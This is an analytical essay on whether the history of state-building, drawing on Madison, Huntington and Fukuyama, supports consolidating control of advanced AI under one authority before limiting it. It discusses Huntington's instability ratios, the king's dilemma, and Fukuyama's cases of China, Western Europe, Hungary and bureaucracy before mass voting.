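# State Capacity Before Accountability: Whether History Supports Consolidating Control of AI First and Constraining It Later

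## What the sequencing argument claims

The great difficulty in framing a government of people over people, wrote James Madison in *The Federalist 51*, is that "you must first enable the government to controul the governed". Then, "in the next place", you have to "oblige it to controul itself". The essay appeared in a New York newspaper in February 1788, as part of a series in defence of the proposed United States Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, but internal evidence points to Madison.)

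The sequencing argument holds that a country should build an effective state before it introduces the rule of law and democracy to constrain it. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for this in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) and quoted James Madison in support. Francis Fukuyama later traced how states, law and accountable government arose in different orders in different places. Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence now follow the same sequence, putting one authority in charge first and working out the limits on it later.

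Madison's "first" and "next" may describe a logical order or an order in time. In the logical reading, limits require a power to limit. For example, a court can forbid the police to do something only if there are police who act on orders, and a parliament can refuse taxes only if a treasury is able to collect them. This reading does not imply any delay, because the limits can be in place before the power is used. In the temporal reading, the power is built now, left unlimited for some years or decades, and limited once it is secure. Only the temporal reading gives grounds for postponing courts or elections.

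The essay fits the logical reading much better. It is about how to divide a government's power in the design, before the government starts work. Madison wants each department to have the means and the motive to resist the others, with a defence that matches the danger. The Constitution he was defending granted powers and divided them in the same document. He also considers protecting minorities through a power independent of society, such as hereditary rulers claim to have, but calls this "a precarious security" because such a power may side with an unjust majority or turn on everyone. A ruler whose limits are put off indefinitely is a power of this type. Madison could have been wrong, so this does not settle what happened in history. But the general argument of his essay goes against the view that limits can wait, which some people cite him to support.

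### State, law and accountability

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions: to tax, keep order, administer and enforce. It ultimately rests on coercion. In a talk on his book *State-Building* (2004), Fukuyama followed the sociologist Max Weber in saying that the essence of the state is its ability to send someone with a uniform and a gun to make you obey. But state capacity takes more than force. Fukuyama uses the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between despotic power, the ability to suppress journalists, opponents or rival ethnic groups, and infrastructural power, the ability to make rules that people follow and to provide safety, health and education. Many governments that look strong have plenty of despotic power but very little infrastructural power.

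The claim that the state "came first" somewhere requires a way to measure state capacity. The usual measure is tax revenue as a share of national income, because collecting taxes takes an organised state and the money pays for everything else the state does. In *What Is Governance?*, Fukuyama (2013) considers this a reasonable start but points out several problems. The United States raised far more in both world wars than it does in peacetime, so a low figure may reflect a choice rather than weakness. Revenue from natural resources or foreign aid is little evidence of whether a government can tax its own people. A government can also collect a great deal and waste it.

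Under the rule of law, the law binds rulers as well as the people they govern. In *Political Order and Political Decay*, Fukuyama (2014) argues that if rulers can change the law to suit themselves, there is no rule of law, however evenly they apply it to everyone else. They have rule by law, in which law is a tool of government. His examples are nineteenth-century Prussia, Meiji Japan and China today. Much of what people praise as legal order under autocrats, such as published regulations and predictable officials, is rule by law. It is an achievement, but it is a form of state capacity and does not limit the person at the top.

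Accountability means procedures, such as elections and parliaments, that let the governed check or remove those who govern. A ruler may look after the public without such procedures, and Fukuyama acknowledges that some unelected governments have been far more responsive than others. But he adds that you usually cannot trust an unconstrained ruler to stay responsive.

A country can have a strong state, the rule of law or democracy without having all three. In Fukuyama's 2014 assessment, China had a strong, well-developed state but weak rule of law and no democracy. Haiti had held democratic elections, but its state and legal order were weak or missing. Singapore had a capable state and the rule of law, but very limited democracy.

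Many people who work in development hold that democracy and good government support each other. Fukuyama regards this as more of a theory than a demonstrated fact, and he keeps the two definitions separate because nobody can test the theory if the definition of good government already includes democracy. The sequencing argument likewise needs a definition of "a strong state" that doesn't include behaving well. Otherwise, it becomes true by definition that strong states are good to have first.

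### Description, cause and prescription

People use "sequencing" for three different claims and shift between them. The descriptive claim is that in the countries that are well governed today, strong states came before the limits on them. The causal claim is that the state coming first made the later limits possible, or made them work better. The prescriptive claim is that limits should be held back on purpose until the state is strong.

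History gives a fair amount of support to the claim that the state came first, but how well the claim fits depends on the country and on whether the limit in question is elections or law. Fukuyama observes that authoritarian states in pursuit of national security built the most modern bureaucracies, with ancient China and Prussia as his leading cases. The United States, Greece and Italy opened up the vote before they had a professional administration, and they developed clientelism, in which politicians hand out jobs and favours in return for votes. The claim fits law less well. In a talk summarised by Carnegie (2011), the Washington research institute, Fukuyama said that the rule of law grew out of organised religion and developed before the modern state in the parts of the world dominated by Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Judaism. China, which had no independent religious institutions,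 did not develop it.

Fukuyama writes, "Sequencing therefore matters enormously." He argues that countries that inherited a modern state from absolutist times have had much less trouble achieving high-quality government than countries where democracy arrived before the state was modern. His claim is about whether officials are honest and competent, not whether a strong, unlimited state tends to become a limited one. The latter is a separate causal claim, and the one that matters most to someone worried about unchecked power. His cases do not obviously support it. Prussia's bureaucracy did end up serving a democracy, but only after Hitler's dictatorship. China, which has the world's oldest tradition of centralised bureaucracy, still had weak rule of law and no democracy when he wrote. A study of the order in which today's democracies built their institutions would leave out the strong states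 that never accepted limits.

Fukuyama himself names military competition as an important force behind modern administration, and a stronger one than economic self-interest. If the threat of war made Prussian officials competent, the absence of elections may have been incidental.

The prescription goes much further than either of the other claims. In *Samuel Huntington's Legacy* (2011), Fukuyama traces it to Huntington's observation that early elections could destabilise a fragile political system. That observation led easily to a development strategy known as the "authoritarian transition", in which a modernising dictatorship first supplies order, a rule of law and economic growth, and democracy comes afterwards.

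By Fukuyama's own test, a dictator who can rewrite the law has supplied only rule by law, not the rule of law. To supply the rule of law he would have to submit to it, and one of the most important limits on him would then arrive early. Proponents of sequencing tend to overlook how much they differ on whether law must come first or can wait. Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy promotion and a leading critic of sequencing, describes it in *How Democracies Emerge* (2007) as the advice to put off democracy until the rule of law and a well-functioning state are in place. A stricter version treats law as one of the constraints that can wait, which is much harder to defend to anyone who has to live under the result.

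Prussia shows how the sequencing argument can be right about history but wrong about what to do now. Even if Prussia had a capable administration before it had democracy, and even if this helped, it does not follow that a badly governed country should suspend its elections today. Prussia's rulers built an efficient administration because their weak geopolitical position forced them to, not as the first stage of a plan for a free parliament. Cancelling elections today would not put a president under that pressure or otherwise oblige him to hire honest tax collectors.

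Fukuyama makes much the same distinction. He denies any preference for authoritarian government. Few countries, he writes, can decide to turn themselves into Singapore, and replacing a badly run democracy with an equally incompetent autocracy "buys you nothing". Some years earlier, in *Liberalism versus State-Building* (2007), he called Carothers "largely correct" in criticising the view that democratic reform should wait, but complained that Carothers took too little account of how violent the creation of nations has usually been. Fukuyama's claim that sequencing matters enormously is therefore consistent with his not recommending it as a policy. He adds that a state can modernise after democracy has arrived, though with difficulty, as the United States did when a coalition of business interests, western farmers and urban reformers eventually overcame clientelism.

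The prescription follows from the causal claim only with further assumptions, mostly about the person who holds power in the meantime. That person must be able to choose the order, must use the years without limits to build something useful, and must give way at the end of them. Carothers thinks advocates of sequencing overestimate both the willingness and the ability of autocrats to do this.

Carothers does not, however, dispute the logic of Madison's point. He agrees that democratisation requires a state with minimal working capacity and a monopoly of force. But he rejects waiting for a state with capable, efficient and impartial institutions, because that could mean waiting forever. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much state capacity is needed before democratisation can begin, which slogans about what comes "first" do little to settle.

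### The version for AI

Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that the development and control of the most capable systems should be brought under one authority, national or international, while that is still possible, because rival developers in a race will not restrain themselves and nobody else can restrain them all. Decisions about what that authority may do and who can overrule it would come afterwards. In this report, "AI consolidation" means the first of these steps.

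This version is a prescription from the outset. No country has a history of consolidated AI authorities that later accepted limits, so any historical support must come by analogy from states and from other powers that states have held. The analogy is weak because the starting conditions differ. Huntington was writing about countries where, as he put it, "governments simply do not govern". He contrasted them with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, where a decision by the President, the Cabinet or the Politburo would very probably take effect. Today's leading AI developers are in working states, chiefly the United States and China, and both governments have the means to tax a company, search its offices or shut it down.

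The best reason for Huntington's order, in which a state builds authority before limiting it, was that there was not yet anything to limit. That reason does not apply in the United States, where courts, Congress and elections already exist and an AI authority could answer to them from the day it opened. Setting it up outside them would exempt a new power from existing limits, which is different from asking a poor, newly independent country to be patient about limits it has not had time to build.

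Defenders of consolidation can fairly reply that a state can govern well in general and badly in one field, and that a government without the expertise or legal powers to stop a dangerous AI project is not governing AI in any useful sense. This reply is stronger for an international AI authority, which would start closer to where Huntington's new states did, because no international body can count on having its decisions carried out as a national cabinet can. But the reply shows only that some capacity is missing, not that the capacity has to be unlimited while someone builds it. The Constitution that Madison defended was an attempt to create a stronger government and divide its power at the same time.

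History can help the sequencing argument only if the order in which state capacity and accountability are built affects the results, after allowing for war, wealth and whatever else the early state-builders had. Even if it does, proponents must still explain why a power without limits would accept them later. Its promise to do so is not believable if it will be free to break that promise, a difficulty known as the commitment problem. Yet some rulers did give way. According to Carnegie's summary of Fukuyama's talk, Parliament forced the king to respond to its demands in seventeenth-century England, while France and Spain remained under absolute rule. It would help to know what made England different, and especially whether it would apply to whoever controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Whoever controlled AGI might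 need much less from the governed than an English king did.

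## Huntington's case for order before participation

Huntington opens *Political Order in Changing Societies* by claiming that the most important political fact about a country is its "degree of government", not its form of government. He therefore put the Soviet Union of 1968 in the same class as the United States and Britain, although he knew it was a dictatorship.

Huntington also cites disorder elsewhere. In the two decades after the Second World War, 17 of the 20 Latin American countries had successful coups. The American defence department figures he gives on page 4 show 34 insurgencies, revolts and wars around the world in 1958 and 57 in 1965. American policymakers had expected economic aid to bring growth and growth to bring stability, but Huntington argues that growth and stability have no necessary connection.

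He suggests on page 7 that Americans missed this because they inherited their government from seventeenth-century England and never had to create one. An American who has to design a political system therefore proposes a bill of rights, a separation of powers and regular elections, all of which limit power. In a country where one battalion and a few colonels can take over, there is little power to limit, and an election may only strengthen the groups that are undermining the government. He writes, "The problem is not to hold elections but to create organizations." He then quotes Madison and concludes that people can have order without liberty but not liberty without order, and that authority "has to exist before it can be limited".

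Huntington wants to build institutions, which he defines on page 12 as "stable, valued, recurring patterns of behavior". He judges their strength by how adaptable, complex, autonomous and coherent they are. He rates an organisation that has handed power peacefully from one generation of leaders to the next above one still led by its founder. On page 18 he adds that the simplest political system, which depends on one individual, is also the least stable. By these criteria, a dictator who gathers all power for himself has not yet created much political order.

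### The three ratios

Huntington's explanation for the disorder is that modernisation raises people's wants, and brings them into politics, faster than political institutions develop. Page 55 expresses this as three fractions:

- Social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- Social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- Political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

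Social mobilisation happens when city life, schooling, literacy and mass media show people other ways of living and lead them to want more. If the economy can't satisfy these new wants, people become frustrated. They may still be able to improve their own lives, such as by moving to the city or starting a business, so the next fraction divides frustration by the chances of getting ahead. Where a few families or foreign companies hold most of the wealth, those chances are scarce and people make demands on the government instead. The effect of those demands depends on whether the country has parties, legislatures and offices that can absorb them and settle the conflicts between them.

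In an invented country, every quantity starts at 1. Over twenty years, radio and primary schools raise social mobilisation to 4, but economic development reaches only 2, so frustration rises to 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Mobility opportunities stay at 1, so participation is 2 ÷ 1 = 2. Institutional strength also stays at 1, so instability is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, twice its starting level. The last two columns show the results if the country had also doubled either its mobility opportunities or its institutional strength.

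| | At the start | After twenty years | With more mobility | With stronger institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social mobilisation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Economic development | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Social frustration** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mobility opportunities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Political participation** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Political institutionalisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Political instability** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

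These quantities have no natural units, so the fractions state relationships and are not meant for calculating values. Substituting each fraction into the next shows that instability equals social mobilisation divided by the product of economic development, mobility opportunities and institutionalisation. Instability halves if any one of those three doubles, so the formula gives no reason to work on political institutions before the economy or social mobility. Fukuyama gives a separate reason to start with institutions in his 2006 foreword to the book, where he argues that in poor countries, political order and competent institutions are a precondition for growth.

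The statistical evidence in this part of the book is suggestive at best. Huntington cites an analysis that sorted 62 countries by how far people's wants exceeded their satisfaction. Only six of the 26 more satisfied countries were highly unstable, and only two of the 36 less satisfied ones were highly stable. The correlation between frustration and instability was 0.50, so frustration accounted for about a quarter of the variation in instability. But the analysis left out the strength of institutions, the part of the theory on which the case for building authority first depends.

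Huntington's evidence about institutions comes from comparing countries. His best comparison, on pages 83 and 84, is between Argentina and India in the 1950s. Argentina had 86 per cent literacy and an income per head of over $500, but it went from coup to counter-coup. India had 20 per cent literacy and an income per head of $72, yet its government was stable. Huntington attributes this stability to the party, founded in 1885, and the civil service, dating from the early nineteenth century, that India already had at independence, and to social change slow enough for these institutions to handle.

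Huntington's example of India is hard to use against early elections, because India was a democracy throughout the years he praises. It does support building institutions early, but those institutions include a mass party that competes for votes as well as a civil service. Pakistan and Sudan had the civil service and the army without comparably strong parties, and on page 85 he says this imbalance gave their armies a strong incentive to move into politics. State capacity alone was not enough to produce the order he wanted, and in those two countries it may have made military rule more likely.

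### Praetorian societies

Huntington calls a society praetorian, after the guard that made and removed Roman emperors, when political participation is high relative to the strength of political institutions. Groups in such a society have no agreed procedure for settling disputes, so each acts on politics directly with whatever means it has. "The wealthy bribe; students riot; workers strike; mobs demonstrate; and the military coup," he writes on page 196. Coups therefore have political causes, and he doubts that foreign training can dissuade an army from staging one. Officers who had attended American courses on civilian supremacy later seized power.

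The ratio of institutions to participation matters, not the absolute level of either, so a country can have better institutions than its neighbour and still be more praetorian if its participation has grown even further. The opposite of a praetorian society is a civic one, where groups must use accepted procedures to gain power. A civic society need not be democratic, and Huntington's example of one with mass participation is the Soviet Union (p. 80). He explains that participation "does not necessarily mean popular control of government" (p. 89). This matters a great deal for the sequencing argument, because a country could solve Huntington's problem completely without its rulers becoming accountable to anyone.

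The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder extended the argument from coups and riots to war. They argued that when a dictatorship begins to open up, old and new elites have to compete for mass support, and if parties and courts are too weak to regulate the competition, elites are tempted to win support by appealing to nationalism. To test this, they classified regimes as democracies, autocracies or mixed cases and compared how often war followed each kind of transition. In *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War* (2002), they reported that war was especially likely after a transition that left autocracy but stalled before coherent democratic institutions were in place. The tendency was stronger where institutions were weak and national officials had little authority. Transitions towards democracy were also significantly more likely to lead to hostilities than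 transitions towards autocracy. Elsewhere they concluded that building institutions should "precede the unleashing of mass electoral politics".

That finding has not held up well. Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers*, re-examined the data and concluded that it does not support the claim. They found very few cases in which a country with weak institutions and an incomplete transition took part in a war at all. The statistical relationship between incomplete democratisation and war depended entirely on the dismemberment of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. The historical cases that Mansfield and Snyder chose to illustrate the theory also rarely involved such countries.

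Mansfield and Snyder (2009) restated their argument in the same issue of the journal, in *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions*. They argue that mass participation combined with weak institutions gives elites the motive and the opportunity to exploit nationalism, which can lead to civil war as well as war between states. This plausibly explains how some wars begin, but a statistical result that depends on the break-up of one empire is a poor basis for telling other countries to postpone elections. Even if the result were sound, it would be a reason to worry about transitions that stall, and one response is to help countries complete them.

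### Concentrating power and sharing it

Before Chapter 3, Huntington's book supports the case for establishing authority first, but that chapter supports it much less. In it, Huntington examines what a traditional government, usually a monarchy, needs to survive modernisation, and finds two requirements that conflict.

The government must be able to carry out reforms, which requires concentrated power. Huntington draws on research by the political scientist James Q. Wilson on innovation in organisations, which suggests that people propose fewer changes but adopt more when power is concentrated than when it is dispersed. Countries that modernise late can copy proposals from earlier modernisers, but they struggle to adopt them because landowners, clergy and local lords stand in the way. So Huntington concludes on page 142 that a modernising society will reform roughly in proportion to how concentrated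 its power is.

Huntington's best illustration is the Habsburg emperor Joseph II, who in the 1780s decreed religious toleration for Protestants, opened the civil service to the middle class and tried to give peasants their own land. The nobles and clergy who stood to lose opposed him in the name of constitutional liberty. This is a serious point in favour of the sequencing argument, because limits on a ruler protect whoever is strong enough to use them, and in a very unequal society those people may use them to defend serfdom.

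Successful reform creates teachers, engineers, merchants and factory workers, who want a say in government. The government must then be able to bring whole groups into the political system. Huntington regards this as an expansion of power rather than a loss, because a government that organises more people can do more. On pages 145 and 146 he sets out a typical order. Power is first concentrated so that reform can happen, then expands to take in new groups, and only later becomes more dispersed, with groups and institutions checking one another.

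Rulers who concentrate power successfully often struggle to extend it to new groups. A centralised monarchy can promote a clever individual from a humble family, but it cannot easily bring a whole class into politics. That would take elections, parties and assemblies, and the monarch has usually weakened or abolished the old assemblies to get his reforms through. Huntington compares several pairs of countries to show this. Eighteenth-century England absorbed its rising classes more easily than France did, although France looked modern and England disorganised. Feudal Japan adapted better than centralised China, although an observer in 1850 would have expected the opposite. Japan had 265 semi-independent domains, and when one failed to respond to Western pressure, another did. Its first modern political party came only 13 years after feudalism formally ended.

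Huntington compares two African countries, centralised Rwanda and decentralised Burundi. In Rwanda, a revolution in 1959 and the massacres that followed had killed or exiled about half the Tutsi minority by 1966. Burundi had gone through coups and assassinations but, when he wrote, had avoided killing on that scale.

From these cases he concludes on page 176 that the more dispersed power is in a traditional system, the less violently it modernises, the more easily it adapts to wider participation, and the more likely it is to become a democracy. He calls the evidence "fairly conclusive", which is too strong for a handful of paired cases. He admitted that peace between Hutu and Tutsi in Burundi was unproven, and in 1972 its Tutsi-led government carried out mass killings of Hutu. The European and Asian pairs have held up better. If he is even roughly right about them, starting with concentrated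 power makes it harder to share power later, and people usually cite the book for nearly the opposite claim.

### The king's dilemma

On pages 177 to 191, Huntington applies this reasoning to the monarchs who still ruled in the 1960s, including the Shah of Iran, the Emperor of Ethiopia and the King of Morocco. A king has to centralise power to modernise his country. Modernisation then produces an educated middle class that approves of his reforms but not of monarchy. He stops being the ruler if he lets these people into politics, and he makes enemies of them if he keeps them out. Huntington calls this the choice between "success" and "survival", and he looks for a way to avoid it.

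The king could become a figurehead and hand power to an elected government, but Huntington knew of no absolute monarchy that had made this change peacefully and directly. Nearly all the constitutional monarchies of his day had grown out of feudal systems, where the king had never held all the power. A ruler who has fought for years to centralise authority is very unlikely to give it up, because he comes to believe that the country cannot do without him. The Shah reportedly said that he would behave like the King of Sweden once Iranians had learned to behave like Swedes. Many subjects of such a ruler may also think he is indispensable, since nobody knows what would replace him.

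Where kings did lose power without a catastrophe, luck often helped. Japan's Meiji emperor was fifteen when he was nominally restored to power. Thailand's king was a passive man who accepted the 1932 revolution and abdicated three years later, though power went to a military-dominated clique rather than to voters. Since Huntington wrote, Bhutan has provided a real counterexample. Its kings themselves promoted the change to a parliamentary system, and it held elections to the lower house in 2008. But Bhutan is very small, and few countries have followed its example.

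Alternatively, the king could share power with an elected parliament. Imperial Germany did this for almost half a century, but Huntington thinks the arrangement is always unstable, because the prime minister has to answer to both the king and parliament. Hassan II of Morocco introduced a constitution in 1962 and hoped that a party of his supporters would win the election the following year, but it won only 69 of the 144 seats. In 1965 he closed parliament and ruled alone. Nepal's king allowed an elected government in 1959 and jailed its prime minister after eighteen months. In 1963 the Shah of Iran dealt with the problem by effectively choosing the candidates himself.

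The king's remaining option is to hold on to power. He can give government jobs to educated people, which works until there are more graduates than jobs. He can slow the pace of reform, but the people he has already educated will resent it. Or he can continue reforming and repress everyone who objects, and depend more and more on his army and police. Iran's reforming prime minister, Ali Amini, wanted to cut the army from 200,000 men to 150,000 to pay for land reform and other projects. The Shah refused to cut the army, and Amini left office. Joseph II issued enlightened decrees but also created Europe's first modern secret police.

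Huntington calls the future of these monarchies "bleak" and expects most of them to end in a coup or a revolution. He was right about some important cases. The Ethiopian army deposed the emperor in 1974, and a revolution overthrew the Shah in 1979. But the kings of Morocco, Jordan and Saudi Arabia still hold real power. Part of the reason may be that a monarchy with oil money can afford to absorb far more educated people than one without, a point Huntington mentions only briefly (p. 187). Such a ruler escapes the dilemma by paying for support and never has to accept limits. An authority that controlled AGI might be in the same position.

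Someone who favours authority first could object that this argument is only about kings, and Huntington does think other rulers have more options. A general can found a political party, and a single-party system can both concentrate power for reform and organise new groups into politics. He gives Mexico, Tunisia, North Korea and North Vietnam as examples (pp. 146–147).

The list shows the flaw in the reply. A single party can bring millions of people into politics without giving them any means of removing its leaders. Such a party can take a country from concentrated power to expanded power, but not to the last stage, in which groups and institutions check one another. Huntington says little about that stage, beyond noting that expansion "may make possible" a new dispersion of power and that some communist governments in eastern Europe were under pressure to allow it. He explains in detail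 how rulers accumulate authority and why they cling to it, but says much less about why a ruler who could keep it would give it up.

### From the book to the authoritarian transition

Those who turned the book into policy used its opening chapters and largely ignored the king's dilemma. The timing helped, because the book appeared in 1968, the year of the Tet offensive, when half a million American troops were in Vietnam and the US effort to develop friendly states had few successes. Fukuyama's foreword describes Huntington as suggesting another way forward through "modernizing authoritarianism", for which many Americans denounced him. This became the strategy of authoritarian transition, in which dictatorship comes first and democracy later.

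The foreword credits leaders of this kind in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Indonesia with the East Asian economic miracle. Growth under a dictator is evidence for only the first half of the strategy. South Korea and Taiwan did later become democracies, but why they did is a separate question. The foreword cites Indonesia's Suharto twice, first as a successful moderniser and then as an example of the instability Huntington predicted, because the financial crisis of 1997–98 destabilised his regime after years of rising expectations.

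Fareed Zakaria, a former student of Huntington's, revived the idea after the Cold War in *The Future of Freedom* (2003), which Fukuyama calls a "somewhat updated variant" of the argument. Zakaria puts the rule of law and individual rights ahead of elections, so his version is the milder form of sequencing, which delays only democracy. Fukuyama adds that after the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq, many people again proposed building the state before holding elections.

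Fukuyama's sharpest criticism in the foreword is of the book's first page, which he thinks was mistaken to rate the Soviet Union as highly as the United States and Britain. Soviet political development turned out to be "something of a Potemkin village", which looked very powerful almost until it collapsed. The weakness was moral, in that many people, including some who had reached the top ranks of the Communist Party, did not believe in its right to rule. He concludes that democracy can destabilise a country in the short run but can also make it more resilient in the long run.

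Huntington had not treated the question as closed. On page 17 he wrote that a major test for the Soviet party would be whether it could find new functions now that the main work of industrialisation was over. It was a good test, and the party failed it, but nobody could have known that in 1968. Fukuyama had a similar problem in 2006, when he noted the surprising stability of the Arab Middle East. He mentioned that the leaders of Libya and Egypt were preparing to hand over to their sons, though he also warned that political stagnation in the region had bred resentment. Five years later, uprisings removed both leaders.

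## Fukuyama's history of the state, law and accountability

Fukuyama studied under Huntington and set out to rewrite Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies*. The project became two volumes: *The Origins of Political Order* (2011), which runs from the primates to the French Revolution, and *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), which continues to the present. In the second, Fukuyama says he reached the same basic conclusions as Huntington, and he credits Huntington with showing that a country must provide basic order before it can be democratic. But in the cases Fukuyama studies, the state, the rule of law and accountability did not develop in a fixed sequence, and in Western Europe law came before the centralised state.

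Fukuyama starts from the view that people naturally favour their relatives and return favours to their friends. Early rulers treated the state as their own property and staffed it with family and followers, which Weber called patrimonial government. A modern state recruits on merit and treats citizens alike, whoever they know. But the tendency to favour family and friends never goes away, so powerful families keep recapturing modern states, a process Fukuyama calls "repatrimonialization". This is a problem for any plan to build the state now and limit it later, because the state may become patrimonial again before the limits are in place.

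### China: a capable state with no law above it

Fukuyama regards China as the first society to create a modern state, and attributes this to war. In a talk on *The Origins of Political Order*, Fukuyama (2011) said the Yellow River basin held about 3,000 tribal entities around 1100 BC. He counts about 1,200 wars in the Spring and Autumn period, then around 450 in the Warring States period. By then only seven states remained, and Qin defeated the last of its rivals in 221 BC.

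In China, conscript armies could beat aristocrats in chariots, so rulers needed to conscript peasants in large numbers. To pay for these armies, rulers had to survey land for taxation and employ officials who could collect the taxes and supply the troops. The wars also killed many of the relatives who would otherwise have held commands, and the survivors learned that family members could be bad generals. China therefore had a state that recruited on merit some eighteen centuries before Europe had anything similar.

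None of this produced a law that bound the emperor, which Fukuyama attributes to China's lack of independent religious institutions. Russia's history suggests that religious belief alone was not enough. Russia was Christian, but its church was always subordinate to the state, and Fukuyama names Russia as the one place in Europe where a monarch acquired power on the Chinese scale. The important factor seems to have been an organisation with its own money and followers that could punish a ruler for breaking the law.

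China's early state prevented such organisations from forming. It was strong enough to suppress independent urban merchants, a hereditary nobility and any religious establishment, and Fukuyama sees the present government's campaign against Falun Gong as part of the same pattern. This part of his history is the most awkward for the sequencing argument, because building the state first removed the groups that might have imposed limits on it.

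The quality of government then depended on who was emperor. A good emperor could act quickly, but nobody could lawfully remove a bad one. Fukuyama's examples of bad rulers range from the first Qin emperor, said to have buried 400 scholars alive, to Mao Zedong. The Wanli Emperor of the Ming dynasty withdrew into his palace and, by Fukuyama's account, signed no decisions for ten years. Unlimited power also did not reliably make the state strong. The Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years of unifying China, and the Han dynasty that replaced it broke down in the third century AD, when elite families took over the government.

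Defenders of sequencing can point to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which all drew on the Chinese tradition of government, modernised under authoritarian rule and later became democracies. Fukuyama calls Huntington "half right" because of these cases, but says Huntington was wrong about most other dictatorships: "They weren't modernizing, they're just dictatorships."

### Western Europe: law before the centralised state

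Fukuyama holds that in Western Europe the rule of law came first, then strong states, and accountability last. The decisive event was a fight between the pope and the Holy Roman Emperor. In the eleventh century, priests could marry and tried to pass church property to their children, and the emperor could make and unmake popes. Pope Gregory VII demanded celibacy, partly to get the Church out of family politics. He also excommunicated the emperor, Henry IV, who waited three days in the snow at Canossa for forgiveness. Their supporters fought for two generations, until the Concordat of Worms in 1122, which Fukuyama regards as giving the Church the right to appoint its own bishops.

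During this conflict the Church also recovered the Justinian Code, a sixth-century compilation of Roman law. The law school at Bologna taught it, and other schools spread it across the continent. So when European kings tried to centralise power from the late sixteenth century on, they faced a legal order that already limited them.

Fukuyama illustrates the difference with how rulers treated defeated rivals. Empress Wu, who founded her own Chinese dynasty in 690, killed much of the nobility that had opposed her. Charles V in Spain and Louis XIV in France both put down revolts by their elites and then, he says, pardoned the rebels. This slightly simplifies the Spanish case, because Charles beheaded several leaders of the revolt before he pardoned most of their followers. But he did not wipe out whole families, which Fukuyama thinks a Chinese emperor would have done.

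England fits the pattern less well. Its Common Law grew out of the king's court after the Norman Conquest, and early kings promoted it because impartial justice made their rule more legitimate. Those kings extended the courts while they extended their own power, so even if England counts as a case of the state coming first, it doesn't support leaving the law until later.

Law without a strong state could also last a very long time. Indian rulers needed the approval of the Brahmins, the priestly class, who interpreted a law that rulers could not make. But Fukuyama says no Indian government ever managed to reorder society as China's did. He sees the effects today in India's difficulty in building dams and factories, while China moved 1.2 million people to make way for the Three Gorges Dam. The people who had to move may not see India's difficulty as a failing.

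This history is consistent with only a weak form of Huntington's principle that authority must exist before anyone can limit it. Medieval kings had some authority, and the law limited it before they had a professional bureaucracy or a monopoly of force. Western Europe is therefore a counterexample to the stronger version of the principle, that a country needs a strong, centralised state before it can have the rule of law.

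### Hungary: limits in the hands of the nobles

Hungary is the best reason in Fukuyama's history to worry about limits that come too early. In 1222, seven years after Magna Carta, the nobles forced King Andrew II to accept a charter called the Golden Bull. Fukuyama's *What's Wrong with Hungary* (2012), in The American Interest, describes the charter as one of the first constitutional limits on a European monarch. According to the summary of his account in *Getting to Denmark*, The Nation's critical review of the first volume, the nobles went on to enrich themselves by weakening the king until he was powerless, and so lost the chance to follow England towards constitutional government.

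Hungary's weakness later did it great harm. After King Matthias Corvinus died in 1490, the country went through internal quarrels and the peasants' war of 1514, which Emil Reich covers in *Hungary and the Slavonic Kingdoms*. The Ottomans took Belgrade in 1521. Five years later they destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohács, where King Louis II died, and Hungary was soon split between the Ottomans, the Habsburgs and a separate Transylvania.

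The Golden Bull preceded the defeat at Mohács by three centuries, so a direct link between them is doubtful. Matthias ruled under the same charter, yet he taxed heavily and kept one of the largest standing armies in Europe. After his death the nobles chose a more pliable king and let the army fall apart. A Hungarian king with legal limits could therefore be strong, as long as the people who controlled the money were willing to pay. The Ottoman Empire was also far larger and richer than Hungary, and might have won anyway.

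According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, Fukuyama thinks these similar charters turned out differently because Magna Carta was a response to a king who had overstepped, and it conveyed that he answered to the English people as a whole. The Golden Bull was meant to ease tensions between the old nobility and a rising gentry, and it created no such solidarity. If this is right, Hungary's trouble was that a narrow class held a veto and used it to avoid paying for defence. That is a reason to be careful about who holds a veto, but a much weaker reason to have none, since a longer period of unlimited monarchy would not have made the nobles more public-spirited.

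### Bureaucracy before the vote

The second volume makes a narrower argument, about the order in which professional officials and mass voting arrive. Fukuyama takes the framework from the American political scientist Martin Shefter's *Political Parties and the State* (1994). A party can seek votes by promising policies that benefit everyone or by handing out favours to individuals. Poor voters with little schooling respond better to favours. If parties can give away government jobs when mass voting begins, they will use them to reward supporters.

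If a merit-based civil service already exists, its officials and their allies will protest when a politician tries to put his own people in, and he may have to back down. In *Democracy and the Quality of the State* (2013), Fukuyama describes states that built modern bureaucracies under authoritarian rule as "inoculated" against a takeover by parties after democratisation.

Fukuyama's main evidence is a comparison of a few countries, which he summarises in *Good Government, Bad Government* (2014), an essay in The American Interest.

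| Country | Mass voting | Merit-based bureaucracy | Party use of public jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | All men in national elections from 1871 | Core in place by the early nineteenth century | Officials largely kept parties out |
| Britain | In stages, complete by 1929 | Reform from the 1850s | Elite patronage, ended fairly quickly |
| United States | White men in the 1820s and 1830s | From 1883 to the 1930s | Pervasive, then slowly reduced |
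| Greece | 1844 to 1864 | Never fully established | Still widespread |
| Italy | After 1946, on Fukuyama's dating | Never fully established | Still widespread |

In Prussia, the process began in 1660, when the ruler, the Great Elector, kept his army after a peace treaty instead of disbanding it. The army needed a steady income, and raising that money meant reorganising the whole administration. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, reformers opened the civil service to the middle class, which gave the service more defenders.

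Greece had little industry when its men got the vote, so the state was the best source of jobs and the parties fought to control it. Italy is a less clear example than the table suggests, because it had given most men the vote in 1912 and then went through two decades of Fascist dictatorship before the elections that Fukuyama counts. The dictatorship did not leave behind a civil service that could resist the parties.

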